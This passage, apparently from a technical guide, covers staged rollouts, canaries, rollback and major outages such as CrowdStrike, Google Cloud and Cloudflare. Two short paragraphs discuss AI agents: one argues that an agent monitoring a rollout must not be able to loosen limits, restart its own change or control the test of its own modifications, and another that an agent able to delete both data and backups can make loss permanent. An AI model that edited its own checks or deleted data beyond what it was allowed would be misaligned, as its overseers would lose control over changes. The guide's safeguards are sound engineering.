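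Over several months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the machines that host customers' software, and 92.4% of its alarms were correct. Li and colleagues report 100% recall, by which they mean that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage. Gandalf may still have missed smaller faults. For the services that manage those machines, they report 99.8% recall, but their counts give a lower figure if recall means the share of real problems caught, as it usually does. Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real problems, so it caught 37 of the 39 real problems, or about 95%. The 99.8% figure matches the share of some 1,200 deployments in which Gandalf missed nothing.

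### Faults that staged rollouts miss

A rare input may never reach the canary. In the example service, a fault that affects one request in a million would occur about once in 100 hours with a 1% canary, and about once an hour after full release. A fault in the shop's end-of-year accounts won't show up in June, however large the canary is. Tests have to cover these cases.

Other faults cause trouble only when the new version handles more of the traffic. Suppose it sends the database three queries per request, where the old version sent one. With a 1% canary, the database's load rises by 2%, which the team will probably miss. At 20% the load rises by 40%, and at full release it triples. The team can detect the fault early by comparing queries per request between the two versions instead of watching the total.

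A team can also send the new version a copy of real traffic and discard its responses, which tests it under heavy load without affecting the responses users get. If the new version can act on the requests, though, a copied order could charge a customer's card twice. The copies can also overload databases that customers depend on. *FIRE* (2026) addresses a version of this problem in which tests of a change still under review call services that handle production traffic. These tests run before any rollout begins, so they need their own limits.

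Some harm appears only after the bake time. A program may slowly use up memory or, as in the Azure Front Door outage, crash during a later cleanup. A drop in quality can take even longer to notice. paddo points out that six hours with 5% of users won't reveal a problem that emerges through complaints three weeks later, as happened with Claude Code.

The canary can also differ from the rest of production. One Azure update passed every early stage but failed in a region in southern France because it was incompatible with another component there. Gandalf was still monitoring the rollout, so only three customer subscriptions were affected. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out a related problem with AI models retrained on recent data. The data may still be shifting during the canary, and the same shift may have damaged the new model.

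Finally, small declines can add up. If 20 changes each raise the failure rate by 1%, the total rise is 22%, yet a 1% canary in the example service would need more than a year to detect any one of them. The theoretical paper *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes comparing each new version of an agent with a fixed older version as well as with its immediate predecessor. Teams could do the same for other software.

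### Who can stop a rollout, and who can restart it

Software and any engineer on duty should be able to stop a rollout without permission. A mistaken stop usually causes a delay, while waiting for approval can turn a small fault into an outage. Restarting should be harder, because the people who want to release a change are likely to explain away the warning.

At Azure, Gandalf stopped an update in the canary regions after failures appeared in a different component. The team behind the update thought the failures were unrelated, and the release manager overrode the stop. Gandalf stopped the update again in the pilot regions for the same reason. This time the team investigated and found that its update was at fault. A repair was already in place when customers in the pilot regions reported problems. Requiring an explanation of the failure and the agreement of someone outside the team before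 restarting the rollout might have caught the fault one stage earlier.

How readily the software should stop a rollout depends on the team and the change. Teams with few engineers tend to prefer fewer false alarms, while teams that run critical services must not miss a fault. When Microsoft updated millions of machines to fix the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws, it set Gandalf to be very sensitive and had enough engineers ready to investigate every alarm.

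An agent can watch a rollout and stop it, but it should not be able to loosen the limits or restart its own change. Lonkar argues that when agents modify themselves, the part that proposes a change should likewise not control the test, and the version under test should stay frozen until the test ends. If an agent keeps editing the canary, the results come from a mixture of versions, and the version that goes live may not be among them.

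### When several changes are in flight

Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can affect each other's measurements and make it harder for people to keep track of the system. This limits how fast a team can release. If each canary takes two hours, a team can run 12 a day. If agents produce 240 changes a day, the team has to test 20 in each canary, shorten the canaries or run them in parallel.

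Bundling makes it harder to find the cause of a fault. If 2% of changes are faulty, a bundle of 20 has a 33% chance of containing at least one. When it does, the pipeline holds back the good changes too. If exactly one change is faulty, the team can find it by repeatedly testing half of the remaining changes, which takes up to five more canaries, or ten hours. The search takes longer if the fault appears only when two changes run together.

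Running canaries in parallel avoids bundling changes together, but engineers must still work out which change caused a fault. Gandalf can help by comparing when and where faults appear with when and where each change was deployed, provided the changes reach different machines at different times. Its accuracy dropped sharply when it didn't compare locations. Gandalf can still attribute a fault to the wrong change if the fault has a delayed effect. For example, a faulty Azure update deleted an important folder without immediate effect, and Gandalf attributed the problem to a later update that tried to use the folder.

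When several changes roll out at once, separate feature flags make it easier to find which one caused a problem. If each change goes to its own random group of users, users with and without that change have about the same mix of the other changes, so the team can compare them to see its effect. The team can then turn off the faulty change and leave the rest running. This works only for changes that can operate independently, so two agents that edit the same payment code should still take turns.

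## Configuration, data and urgent patches that skip the stages

Staged rollouts usually apply to code, but many companies change settings and data on every machine at once, often within seconds. Several of the largest recent outages began that way. Security patches also create pressure to skip the stages, because unpatched machines stay open to attack while a canary runs.

### Why settings travel faster than code

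A running program reads its configuration from files or a database, so an engineer can change its behaviour without building or installing a new version. Suppose the online shop keeps its delivery charges in a table. Raising the charge from five dollars to six takes one edit, and every customer sees the new price at once. If someone leaves the field blank by mistake, that error also reaches every checkout at once.

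Companies have good reasons for such a fast path. When a new kind of attack appears, a security company wants every machine it protects to recognise it within minutes. When a customer buys a larger quota (a limit on how much of a service it may use), the new limit should apply in every region, or requests will succeed in one region and fail in another. During an outage, engineers need a switch that works before the damage spreads.

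These reasons justify the speed, but not the lack of checks that often comes with it. Teams tend to treat configuration as data and keep it outside the shared code, where nobody reviews or tests it. Programs generate some of it every few minutes, too often for anyone to read. paddo observes that the fastest controls are usually open to more people and get less review, and cites a run of GitHub incidents in February 2026, nearly all caused by configuration, including a cache setting and a change of permissions. The lack of checks is avoidable, since Meta puts configuration through the same health check as code.

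In the outages below, a change to configuration or data was the trigger, but the code also had a latent defect.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs partly inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike released new versions in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it sent the files Falcon used to recognise new attacks to everyone at once, whatever version a customer had chosen.

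At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its Falcon security software a file with new rules for spotting the misuse of named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange messages. According to the company's root cause analysis, such rules could refer to 21 values, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the 21st position, so Falcon had never tried to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value there, which made Falcon read past the end of the list and crash Windows. CrowdStrike's program for checking files before release was also designed for 21 values, so it approved the file.

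CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Withdrawing the file did not repair them, and many crashed again each time they started, before they could download the correction. Technicians had to start them in a recovery mode and delete the file, often by hand and with a separate encryption key for each disk. About 99% of the Windows machines that ran Falcon were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crashes.

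CrowdStrike then made Falcon check the length of the list before reading from it, and corrected the program that approves the files. It also began to release these files in stages and gave customers some control over when they receive them. Of these changes, staging would have helped most. If the first stage had reached one in a thousand of the affected computers, about 8,500 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The crashes came so soon after the download that waiting ten minutes before the next stage would probably have been enough to notice them.

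### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Before Google Cloud carries out a customer's request, a system called Service Control checks that the customer has permission and is within quota. On 29 May 2025, Google added code for a new kind of quota check. It rolled the code out region by region, as usual, but the code ran only when a quota policy used the new feature, and none did yet. The rollout therefore tested almost nothing, as at Knight Capital, where the new code had no real orders to handle.

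On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, someone added a policy with blank fields to the database that Service Control reads. Quotas apply worldwide, so the database copied the policy to every region within seconds. The new code could not handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed in every region, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

According to Google's incident report, engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. The new code had an emergency off switch, which Google calls a "red button", and engineers finished applying it everywhere about 40 minutes after the incident began. Most regions then recovered. In the largest ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all depended on. The region in Iowa took about two hours and 40 minutes to recover, and some products had problems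 for longer. The public status page was also down, so Google's first notice to customers came almost an hour late.

Google promised to roll out global data gradually, leaving time to detect problems, even if the business wanted it everywhere at once. New code in critical programs would be behind a feature flag that starts switched off. Google concluded in its report that engineers would have caught the fault in testing with such a flag. Copies of a program would wait for random intervals before restarting, so that they don't all start at the same time. Google also planned to make Service Control fail open, so that requests go through if a check breaks.

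Failing open suits some checks better than others. If the shop can't check whether a customer has exceeded a limit on gift-wrapping, it loses little by accepting the order. If it can't check a password, it should fail closed and refuse the login. The shop has to choose between the two for each check before that check breaks.

### Cloudflare's two outages and "Code Orange"

Cloudflare carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites and filters out attacks. One of its filters distinguishes people from bots using a file of "features", the characteristics of a request that the filter examines. Every five minutes, a program produced a new copy of the file from a database and sent it to the whole network.

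On 18 November 2025 at 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on that database, and the program's query began to return duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past 200, the most that Cloudflare's traffic-handling software had reserved memory for. The software did not handle the resulting error and crashed, so visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

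Cloudflare's engineers were applying the permissions change to the database in stages, but each bad file that resulted went to the whole network. The gradual update also made the diagnosis harder. The program produced a good or bad file depending on which part of the database answered its query, so the network recovered and failed again every few minutes. The engineers at first suspected an attack.

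The engineers stopped generating new files at 14:24 and sent out an old one. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and all services were normal at 17:06, nearly six hours after the first errors. Matthew Prince, the chief executive, called it Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019. One planned repair, which paddo quotes from Cloudflare's report, is to check the company's own configuration files "in the same way we would for user-generated input".

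The next outage came on 5 December, before Cloudflare had finished those repairs, and it began with an urgent security fix. Two days earlier, the developers of React, a popular tool for building websites, had disclosed a flaw that let attackers run their own commands on a server. To protect its customers, Cloudflare began to inspect a larger part of each incoming request and rolled this change out gradually. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so engineers turned it off through a different system, which sends settings to the entire network within seconds.

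Engineers had never used the off switch on that type of rule. Cloudflare's older traffic-handling software looked for a result from the disabled rule, found none and returned an error. This defect had been present for years. The outage affected customers who were still on the older software and used a particular set of protections. They accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Engineers reversed the setting, and service returned after about 25 minutes. The same system spread both the fault and the repair in seconds. Companies are reluctant to give up such fast paths partly because they also deliver repairs quickly.

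On 19 December, Cloudflare announced a repair programme, "Code Orange: Fail Small", that took priority over its other work. It had three parts:

- Configuration would go out in stages, with automatic health checks and rollback, as Cloudflare's software releases already did.
- Engineers would examine how each traffic-handling program behaves when it receives bad data. A program that gets a corrupt file should record the error and use the last good version, or pass traffic on without that particular check.
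- Staff would get faster emergency access. In November, some of the tools they needed for repairs depended on Cloudflare services that were down.

Cloudflare aimed to extend the programme to all production systems by the end of March 2026. On 20 February, a change made as part of that programme caused another outage. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, and engineers had automated the removal of addresses that customers no longer wanted there. The new code was supposed to request only the addresses awaiting deletion, but it left a value blank, so the system returned every address and the code began deleting them all. It withdrew about 1,100 address ranges before an engineer stopped it, and Cloudflare finished restoring everything about seven hours after the outage began. Cloudflare then planned to roll out this kind of change in stages too, and to add a limit that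 stops unusually large withdrawals.

The February outage is evidence that, a month before the deadline, some changes could still take customers offline without an automatic check to stop them. It doesn't show how far the programme had progressed by the end of 2026. An experiment like Azure's drill, in which engineers send out a deliberately faulty file and see how far it gets, would be a stronger test than a list of finished repairs.

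### Checking, staging and keeping the last good file

The companies' repairs are similar. They check the files their own programs produce as strictly as input from outside, release them in stages, and keep the old version in use when a new one fails. The table lists these three safeguards alongside the four outages of 2024 and 2025.

| Outage | Check the file before use | Release it in stages | Keep the last good version |
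|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A check existed but shared the mistake; loading the file on a test computer would have revealed the crash | The first computers crash within minutes | Falcon returns to the previous file after a crash |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | The check rejects a policy with blank fields | One region crashes | Service Control continues with the old policies |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | The check rejects a file with more than 200 features | A few machines crash | The filter continues with the old list |
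| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | Little help, because the setting was valid and the fault was in the code | A few machines return errors | The software continues with the old rules |

Of the three, only staging would have limited all four without anyone having to foresee the particular fault or make the program survive it. The other two still matter because they can protect even the canary.

Suppose the shop generates its price table every night. A good check would first confirm that the file is complete, that every product has a price, and that no price is negative. It would then compare the file with yesterday's and, if the number of products has doubled or a third of the prices have changed, hold it until a person looks at it. Finally, it would load the file into a copy of the real checkout program and place a few orders, because a separate checker may be built on the same wrong assumption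 as the file, as happened at CrowdStrike.

If the check fails, checkout keeps yesterday's prices and the software alerts an engineer. This works only if the program keeps the old file until it has loaded the new one successfully, and has a sensible rule for deciding that a file is good. Azure Front Door saved a harmful configuration as its last known good version because the servers crashed only after the health checks had passed. A safer system keeps several old versions and waits a while before it marks a new one as good. Old data also becomes harmful at some age. Checkout can use yesterday's prices for a day, but it shouldn't rely on last month's list of stolen credit cards.

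New settings can go out in stages over 20 minutes, while a rollback to a version that was in use an hour ago can go to every machine at once. Emergency switches should also work in seconds, but engineers should rehearse them on each kind of rule or feature they might have to turn off. On 5 December, Cloudflare's switch failed on a type of rule that nobody had tried it on.

### The outages of November 2026

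In November 2026, a run of failures in the United States raised the question of whether companies were installing security patches too hastily. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 12 November, and the next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights nationwide. JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble reaching their accounts on 16 November. Tucker and Toropin (2026) reported in *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* that an internal network for classified information at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, was offline on 17 November.

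The argument that patches were to blame starts with the number of flaws that AI models now find. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Stanciuc's *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (2026). In *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Network Outages* (17 November 2026), Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that organisations were under pressure to repair such flaws immediately, "often all at once", on systems not built for it. He saw no sign of an attack and thought the evidence so far pointed to "legitimate efforts to secure our systems". However, IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) notes that his statement named no affected systems, gave no technical findings and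 established no common cause.

*'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Warner's team linked badly installed patches to the NSA outage and the "banking outages". The Washington Sun reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress the same thing. The newspaper relied on three anonymous sources, and Stanciuc notes that her publication had not verified the report. Warner's office and the newspaper's sources may have been describing the same conversations, in which case their accounts count as one piece of evidence.

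The clearest statement by a named person inside a bank came a week later, when Brian Moynihan, chief executive of Bank of America, said that real-time patching in response to AI had caused recent banking glitches. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reported his remarks on 24 November.

The organisations' own first explanations neither confirm nor rule out a link:

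| Organisation | Its explanation | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in a hardware system on its own premises | Whether a patch introduced or exposed the bug |
| NSA | "Temporary degradation" during scheduled routine maintenance | Whether the maintenance included security patches |
| Bank of America | Patching, according to its chief executive | Which failures and which patches this covers |

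The NSA's statement did not mention patches, although routine maintenance often includes them. JPMorgan's spokesman called the failure "a Chase-only issue" that affected other banks only in their transactions with Chase, according to *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026). The article also reports that Bank of America's own services were working that day, but Forlini lists the bank among those that had outages that week. Customers of Wells Fargo, Capital One and U.S. Bank also reported problems. *Banks, Flights, Spy Networks* (Gatz, 2026) notes that nobody has established whether those were separate failures or effects of the one at Chase.

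The explanations given for two of the week's failures suggest that patches were not the cause. Microsoft said its outage was "not related to cyber or AI". The FAA traced its failure to a new router that a contractor had installed while replacing copper lines with fibre, though its investigation was continuing. The router apparently flooded an old network with data and disrupted radar and radio at 17 of the FAA's 22 centres for high-altitude traffic. The agency then switched off the 68 new routers already in service, Gatz reports.

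Trump administration officials said that the incidents were unrelated. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told reporters that each had a different cause, but also said that companies' patching was at times "creating short-term disruption", according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Both statements can be true, because a surge of patches could cause several failures with different technical causes.

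The steep rise in the number of patches is well established, and a bank's chief executive has blamed patching for failures. A link to the outages at Chase and the NSA is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from a spokesperson and anonymous sources. Nobody has published a technical account that names the patch, the system it broke and the checks it skipped. Most of the reports credit AI with finding the flaws and do not blame an agent for installing a faulty patch.

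### The risk of waiting and the risk of hurrying

More patches would cause more failures even if each was as safe as before. Suppose one fix in 500 breaks something important, independently of the rest. The chance of at least one failure in a month is then about 29% with 170 fixes and about 94% with 1,400. These figures only illustrate the effect of volume, because real updates bundle many fixes together and most organisations don't need all of them.

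Rushing a patch can also make it less safe. Yuval Itzchakov, a security executive quoted by The Straits Times, said that emergency patches reach core systems within hours, often without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on. Amit Shah, the founder of an AI company, told Forlini that the person who approves a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". Such an approval adds little because the approver lacks the facts that could lead to a refusal.

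But delaying a patch is also dangerous. According to Gatz, the FBI warned on 13 November that criminals and state-backed hackers had been using an AI tool called ARTEX to automate attacks since August, and that some had gained privileged access in under three hours. McAfee (2026), in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*, quotes the journalist Nicole Perlroth as writing that the "mean time to exploit" had fallen to minus seven days. The negative figure means that, on average, attackers start to use a flaw before it is patched or publicly disclosed.

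That average covers only the flaws that attackers exploit, which are a small share of those disclosed. Of 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, 1,363 (about 1.4%) were known to have been exploited, according to figures from the security company VulnCheck reported by The Straits Times. The true share is higher, since some attacks go unnoticed, and a patch can help attackers, who compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Even so, an organisation that treats every patch as an emergency will take many risks with its own systems for little protection.

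A rough calculation can show how long a canary is worth running. Let *f* be the chance that a patch causes an outage, *c* the share of such faults that a canary would catch, and *O* the cost of the outage. The canary then saves *fcO* on average. If it delays the patch by *T* hours, attackers have a chance *a* of breaking in during each hour, and a break-in costs *A*, then the delay costs about *aTA* on average. The canary is worthwhile when *fcO* is greater than *aTA*.

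Suppose a bank's patch has a 2% chance of causing a 10-million-dollar outage, and a canary would catch three-quarters of such faults. The canary would save 150,000 dollars on average. If a break-in would cost 100 million dollars and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each hour the machines stay unpatched, each hour of delay costs 10,000 dollars on average. A one-hour canary is therefore well worth running. A four-day delay would cost about 960,000 dollars, far more than the 200,000 dollars that even a perfect canary would save.

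If attackers are already using the flaw and the chance rises to 1% per hour, an hour's delay costs a million dollars. The bank should then hurry, but a five-minute canary costs only about $83,000 and is still worthwhile if it catches the same faults as a longer one. It can do so when the likely faults are crashes or failed logins, which appear at once.

The inputs are guesses, and the two kinds of harm differ in more than cost, because an outage can be fixed but a data theft can't be undone. In an interview with Forlini, Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a US non-profit group, compared the situation to a cracked bridge, where closing it for repairs is disruptive but a collapse is worse. He expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems. Even urgent patches can be released in stages, though, just as a bridge can be repaired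 one lane at a time.

### A shortened rollout for urgent patches

When attackers are exploiting a flaw, or probably soon will be, a team can shorten the normal rollout to an hour or two and still keep the canary. The times below are illustrative.

1. **Decide whether the patch is urgent (10 minutes).** Someone who knows the system checks whether it uses the faulty component, whether attackers can reach it from the internet and whether they are already exploiting it. If not, the patch takes the normal route.
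2. **Reduce the exposure.** The team may be able to block the dangerous kind of request or turn off the vulnerable feature while it prepares the patch. This is also a production change and needs its own canary, as Cloudflare's outage on 5 December demonstrated.
3. **Run the quickest tests (15 minutes).** The team installs the patch on a test copy, restarts it and tries the most important actions, such as logging in and paying. It also lists the systems that depend on the patched component, so that the approver can see what might break.
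4. **Patch a canary (15 minutes).** The canary includes at least one machine of each important type and handles real requests. The team watches for severe faults only.
5. **Patch about a tenth of the machines (15 minutes).** The most exposed machines go first. This step can reveal faults that appear only under heavier load or on less common equipment.
6. **Patch the rest in a few groups.** The old version stays available, and the measures from step 2 stay in place until the end, because rolling back a security patch reopens the flaw.

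Steps this short can't reveal a small rise in failures, so monitoring has to continue for days after the patch is fully deployed. Teams should also avoid installing many urgent patches together, because they then can't tell which one caused a fault. If 12 patches arrive on the same day and attackers are using two of the flaws, those two go first, each with its own canary, and the other ten wait for the normal schedule. This takes people who can judge which flaws matter. Forlini reports that Bank of America had 3,000 employees working on flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model and hired 1,000 contractors to help. If such a team only installs patches, without ranking or testing them, it will clear the queue faster but break more systems.

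## Detecting a bad change and rolling it back

Some faults appear only hours or months after a rollout has finished. The harm they do depends on how soon someone notices and whether the team still has a safe version to return to.

### Alarms on what users experience

A service-level objective is a numerical target for how well a service works for its users over a set period. The online shop might decide that 99.9% of checkout attempts should succeed over any 30 days. Engineers call the remaining 0.1% the error budget. With two million attempts a month, the shop can have 2,000 failures and still meet its target.

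The budget helps a team decide how urgent a problem is. If 0.1% of checkouts fail, the budget lasts 30 days, but if 1% fail, it runs out in three days.

| Share of checkouts that fail | Time until the budget runs out | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 days | None |
| 0.3% | 10 days | Someone investigates on the next working day |
| 1% | 3 days | An alarm calls an engineer, day or night |
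| 10% | 7 hours | The pipeline also rolls back a change that has just gone out |
| 100% | 43 minutes | The same, and staff tell customers |

The team must also choose the period over which to measure. Two failed checkouts could set off the alarm if the period is five minutes at night, but the alarm would come too late if the period is a whole day. A common compromise is to sound the alarm only when the failure rate exceeds 1% over both the past hour and the past five minutes. The longer period filters out brief blips, and the shorter one stops the alarm soon after a repair. A severe fault still triggers it quickly. If traffic is steady and every checkout fails, the hourly average passes 1% after 36 seconds.

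Alarms, like canary checks, should respond mainly to what users experience, since a team can't foresee every cause of trouble. Measurements of processors and databases are more useful once an engineer is looking for the cause.

Error counts miss some bad changes. If a new version of an online shop hides the "Pay" button on some phones, no request fails, because those customers never send a payment request. The shop should compare the number of completed orders with the number in the same hour of earlier weeks. It can also run a program that places a test order every minute, which is especially useful at night, when there are few real customers.

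### Linking a symptom to a change

Most outages begin with a change, so an engineer who gets an alarm usually starts by asking what changed. To answer quickly, the team needs a single log that records the time, place and owner of every change, including changes to code, flags, settings, data and prompts. The log should also include automatic actions, such as moving traffic from one group of servers to another, because these can expose a hidden defect even when nobody has deployed anything.

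Timing alone is weak evidence, because if the shop makes 48 changes a day, about four will fall in any two-hour period, most of them harmless. The engineer can narrow the search by comparing failure rates across software versions, regions, flags and device types. If 9% of checkouts fail on the new version and 0.1% on the old one, the new version is the likely cause. If checkouts fail equally often on both, the engineer should look for something the versions share, such as a database.

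Reversing the suspected change is another way to test whether it caused the failures, which should stop if it did. But the engineer first has to know that the old version is safe to run, which it wasn't at Knight Capital.

### Three changes that made Claude Code worse

A program can easily count failed payments, but a slight decline in the quality of an AI agent's work is harder to measure. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes.

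| Went live | What the change was meant to do | What went wrong | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Shorten long waits by lowering the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Users found the agent less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March | Make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break by clearing old reasoning once | A bug cleared it at every later turn, so the agent forgot why it had done things | 10 April |
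| 16 April | Shorten replies with a new line in the prompt | The quality of its code fell | 20 April |

Tests had shown that the first change slightly lowered intelligence and made waits much shorter on most tasks, and Anthropic thought the tradeoff was worth it. Users disagreed. Anthropic then made the effort setting easier to see and change, but most people stayed on the default, so it restored the previous default.

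The second change introduced a bug that got past several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and trial use by staff. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for Anthropic to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The new line in the prompt limited the agent to 25 words between actions and usually to 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests while removing lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect. One test showed a 3% drop for two models.

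A drop of that size is easy to miss. If an agent's success rate falls from 70% to 67%, a team would need about 3,000 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, according to the formula used earlier for response times. With 200 tasks each, the difference between two equally good versions would often exceed three percentage points by chance. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number needed, but a small test set can still only rule out large declines.

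The three changes also reached different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

Monitoring how much text the system reprocessed in each session might have exposed the second change sooner. The bug kept making the system reprocess text it would otherwise have reused, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. A program could have measured the reprocessing separately for sessions with a long break and raised an alarm, without having to judge the quality of any answer.

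Anthropic responded by requiring broader tests, bake time and a gradual rollout for any change that might make the agent less intelligent. More of its staff now use the exact public version. It also ran its AI reviewer on the faulty code again. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the related code, while Opus 4.6 missed it. This supports giving reviewers more context, but one known bug is not enough to estimate how often the newer model would miss others or raise false alarms.

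LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticised Anthropic for taking seven weeks to explain the decline, during which users assumed the problem was their own. Such silence can also slow detection, because people who blame themselves have less reason to report a fault. Anthropic said users' reports had allowed it to find and fix the problems.

### How to roll back

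A team can make most of a rollback routine by preparing for it before the release.

1. The pipeline gives every build its own version number and stores it unaltered, along with the settings, prompt and model version that go with it. Rebuilding the old code during an outage takes longer, and the result may differ if an outside library has changed.
2. The team sets an automatic trigger, such as a failure rate above 10% for two minutes. It applies for a few hours after each release. Later, a person should decide, because newer changes may depend on the one under suspicion.
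3. When the trigger fires, the pipeline stops all other changes to the service. Otherwise someone may reinstall the fault or confuse the diagnosis. Microsoft blocked further configuration changes in this way during the Azure Front Door outage, CRN reports.
4. The pipeline turns off the feature flag or sends traffic to machines with the old version, if either is possible, and then reinstalls the old version everywhere else.
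5. The team verifies the result. Every machine should have the old version, and the failure rate should be back to normal.
6. An engineer removes the faulty edits from the shared code. If they stay there, the next build will bring the fault back.

Verification includes checking for what the fault left behind, such as duplicate orders or messages stuck in a queue, and continues after the main measurements recover. After Microsoft reversed a networking change that had disrupted its office services on 24 July 2026, it kept monitoring them to confirm full recovery, according to the University of Toronto's *Microsoft 365 Service Degradation (North America)* (2026).

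A rollback that nobody has rehearsed may fail when the team needs it. Someone may have deleted the old build, or a password it relies on may have expired. For a realistic rehearsal, the team should install the new version on a copy of production, let it save some orders, return to the old version and then open those orders. If the team only reinstalls the old version on fresh data, it won't find out whether that version can read what the new one saved. It should also time the rollback. If it wants to end a bad release within ten minutes and its alarms take four minutes to go off, the rollback has to take less than six.

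### Why the old version must be able to read new data

A rollback replaces the code but leaves the data as it is. If the shop withdraws its split-delivery code after a day, the database still holds a day's worth of orders with two addresses. The old version may crash when it opens one of these orders, or it may read only the first address and send everything there, which is worse because no alarm goes off.

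The old version can destroy data that the new version wrote. Suppose a customer with a split order corrects a phone number after the rollback. The old code loads the order, ignores the field it doesn't recognise and saves the order without it, which erases the second address. Queued messages, temporary copies of data, and information that the new version stored in customers' browsers can cause similar problems.

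The usual solution takes two releases. The first can read the new format but doesn't write it. Once this version is running reliably on every machine, the second release starts to write the new format. If the second release fails, the team returns to the first, which can read everything in the database. The team can't safely go back any further. It has to plan for the extra release at the design stage.

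### A database change in four steps

Changing the structure of a database needs the same care. Suppose the shop stores each order's delivery address in a column called `address`, which has room for only one. The team wants to move to a new column, `addresses`, which can hold a list. Machines with the old code still need the old column, so the team proceeds as follows:

1. **Add the new column.** The column starts empty, and the existing code ignores it.
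2. **Write both.** The team deploys code that saves every address in both columns but still reads the old one. When every machine has this code, a program copies the addresses of existing orders into the new column, skipping any order that already has one there. It works in small batches so that customers don't have to wait for the database. Two million orders, copied 1,000 at a time at one batch a second, take about 33 minutes. The team then compares the two columns and repairs any differences.
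3. **Switch reads.** The code starts to read the new column, first for 1% of requests and then for more, and continues to write both.
4. **Drop the old column.** The team stops writing to the old column, checks that nothing still uses it, and deletes it.

| Step | Code writes to | Code reads from | Can the team go back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add the new column | Old | Old | Yes |
| 2. Write both | Both | Old | Yes, but it must repeat the copying before it tries again |
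| 3. Switch reads | Both | New | Yes, by reading the old column again. **This is the last point of safe return.** |
| 4. Drop the old column | New | New | No quick way back |

Rollback stops being safe when the code stops writing to the old column, even if the column still exists. New orders then have no address in that column, so the old code could not deliver them. The team could copy the missing addresses back, but that takes time during an outage. If the column has been deleted, the team would have to recreate it first.

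In step 2, the team has to check that it hasn't missed a server. A server that still writes only to the old column would produce orders with no address in the new column, and those addresses would seem to vanish in step 3.

The wait before step 4 should be longer than the interval between uses of the data. If an accounting program reads the old column once a month, a week without errors is very weak evidence that the column is no longer needed. Keeping an extra column for two months usually adds almost no burden.

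Split delivery should stay switched off until the team is confident in step 3, because the old column can hold only one address. Once customers have placed split orders, turning off the flag prevents new ones, but the code that handles two addresses has to stay until the shop has delivered the existing ones.

### Changes that nobody can undo

Rollback can't recall anything that has already left the system or restore data that no longer exists. For changes that could have either effect, the team needs safeguards before the action and a way to repair the damage afterwards.

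| Change | Safeguard beforehand | Repair afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a message | A short delay, and a small first batch | A correction or apology |
| Moving money | A limit on amounts, and a unique number for each payment so that a retry can't repeat it | A refund, which is a new payment |
| Deleting data | Hiding the data for 30 days before erasing it | Restoring a backup, without anything added since |
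| Publishing a mobile app | A gradual release, and flags that the company controls from its servers | A corrected version, which users still have to install |

If the shop emails 500,000 customers at once, a wrong price reaches all of them. The shop can limit the damage by sending 1,000 emails first and waiting 20 minutes for complaints before sending the rest. An approval step also makes more sense here than for a change that software can reverse, since approval takes minutes and the mistake may be permanent.

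A repair may not undo all the harm. If a shop charges a customer twice, the customer may miss a rent payment before the refund arrives. A backup from midnight doesn't contain the morning's orders, and restoring it can take hours. Backups also need separate permissions, because an agent that can delete both the data and the backups can make the loss permanent.

A company that publishes a mobile app doesn't control when users install a new version. App stores also expect each update to have a higher version number, so to roll back, the company has to publish its old code as a new version. Some users will keep the faulty version for months. The company's servers therefore have to keep supporting several versions of the app, and a flag on the server may be the only quick way to turn off a broken feature.

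### When to roll forward

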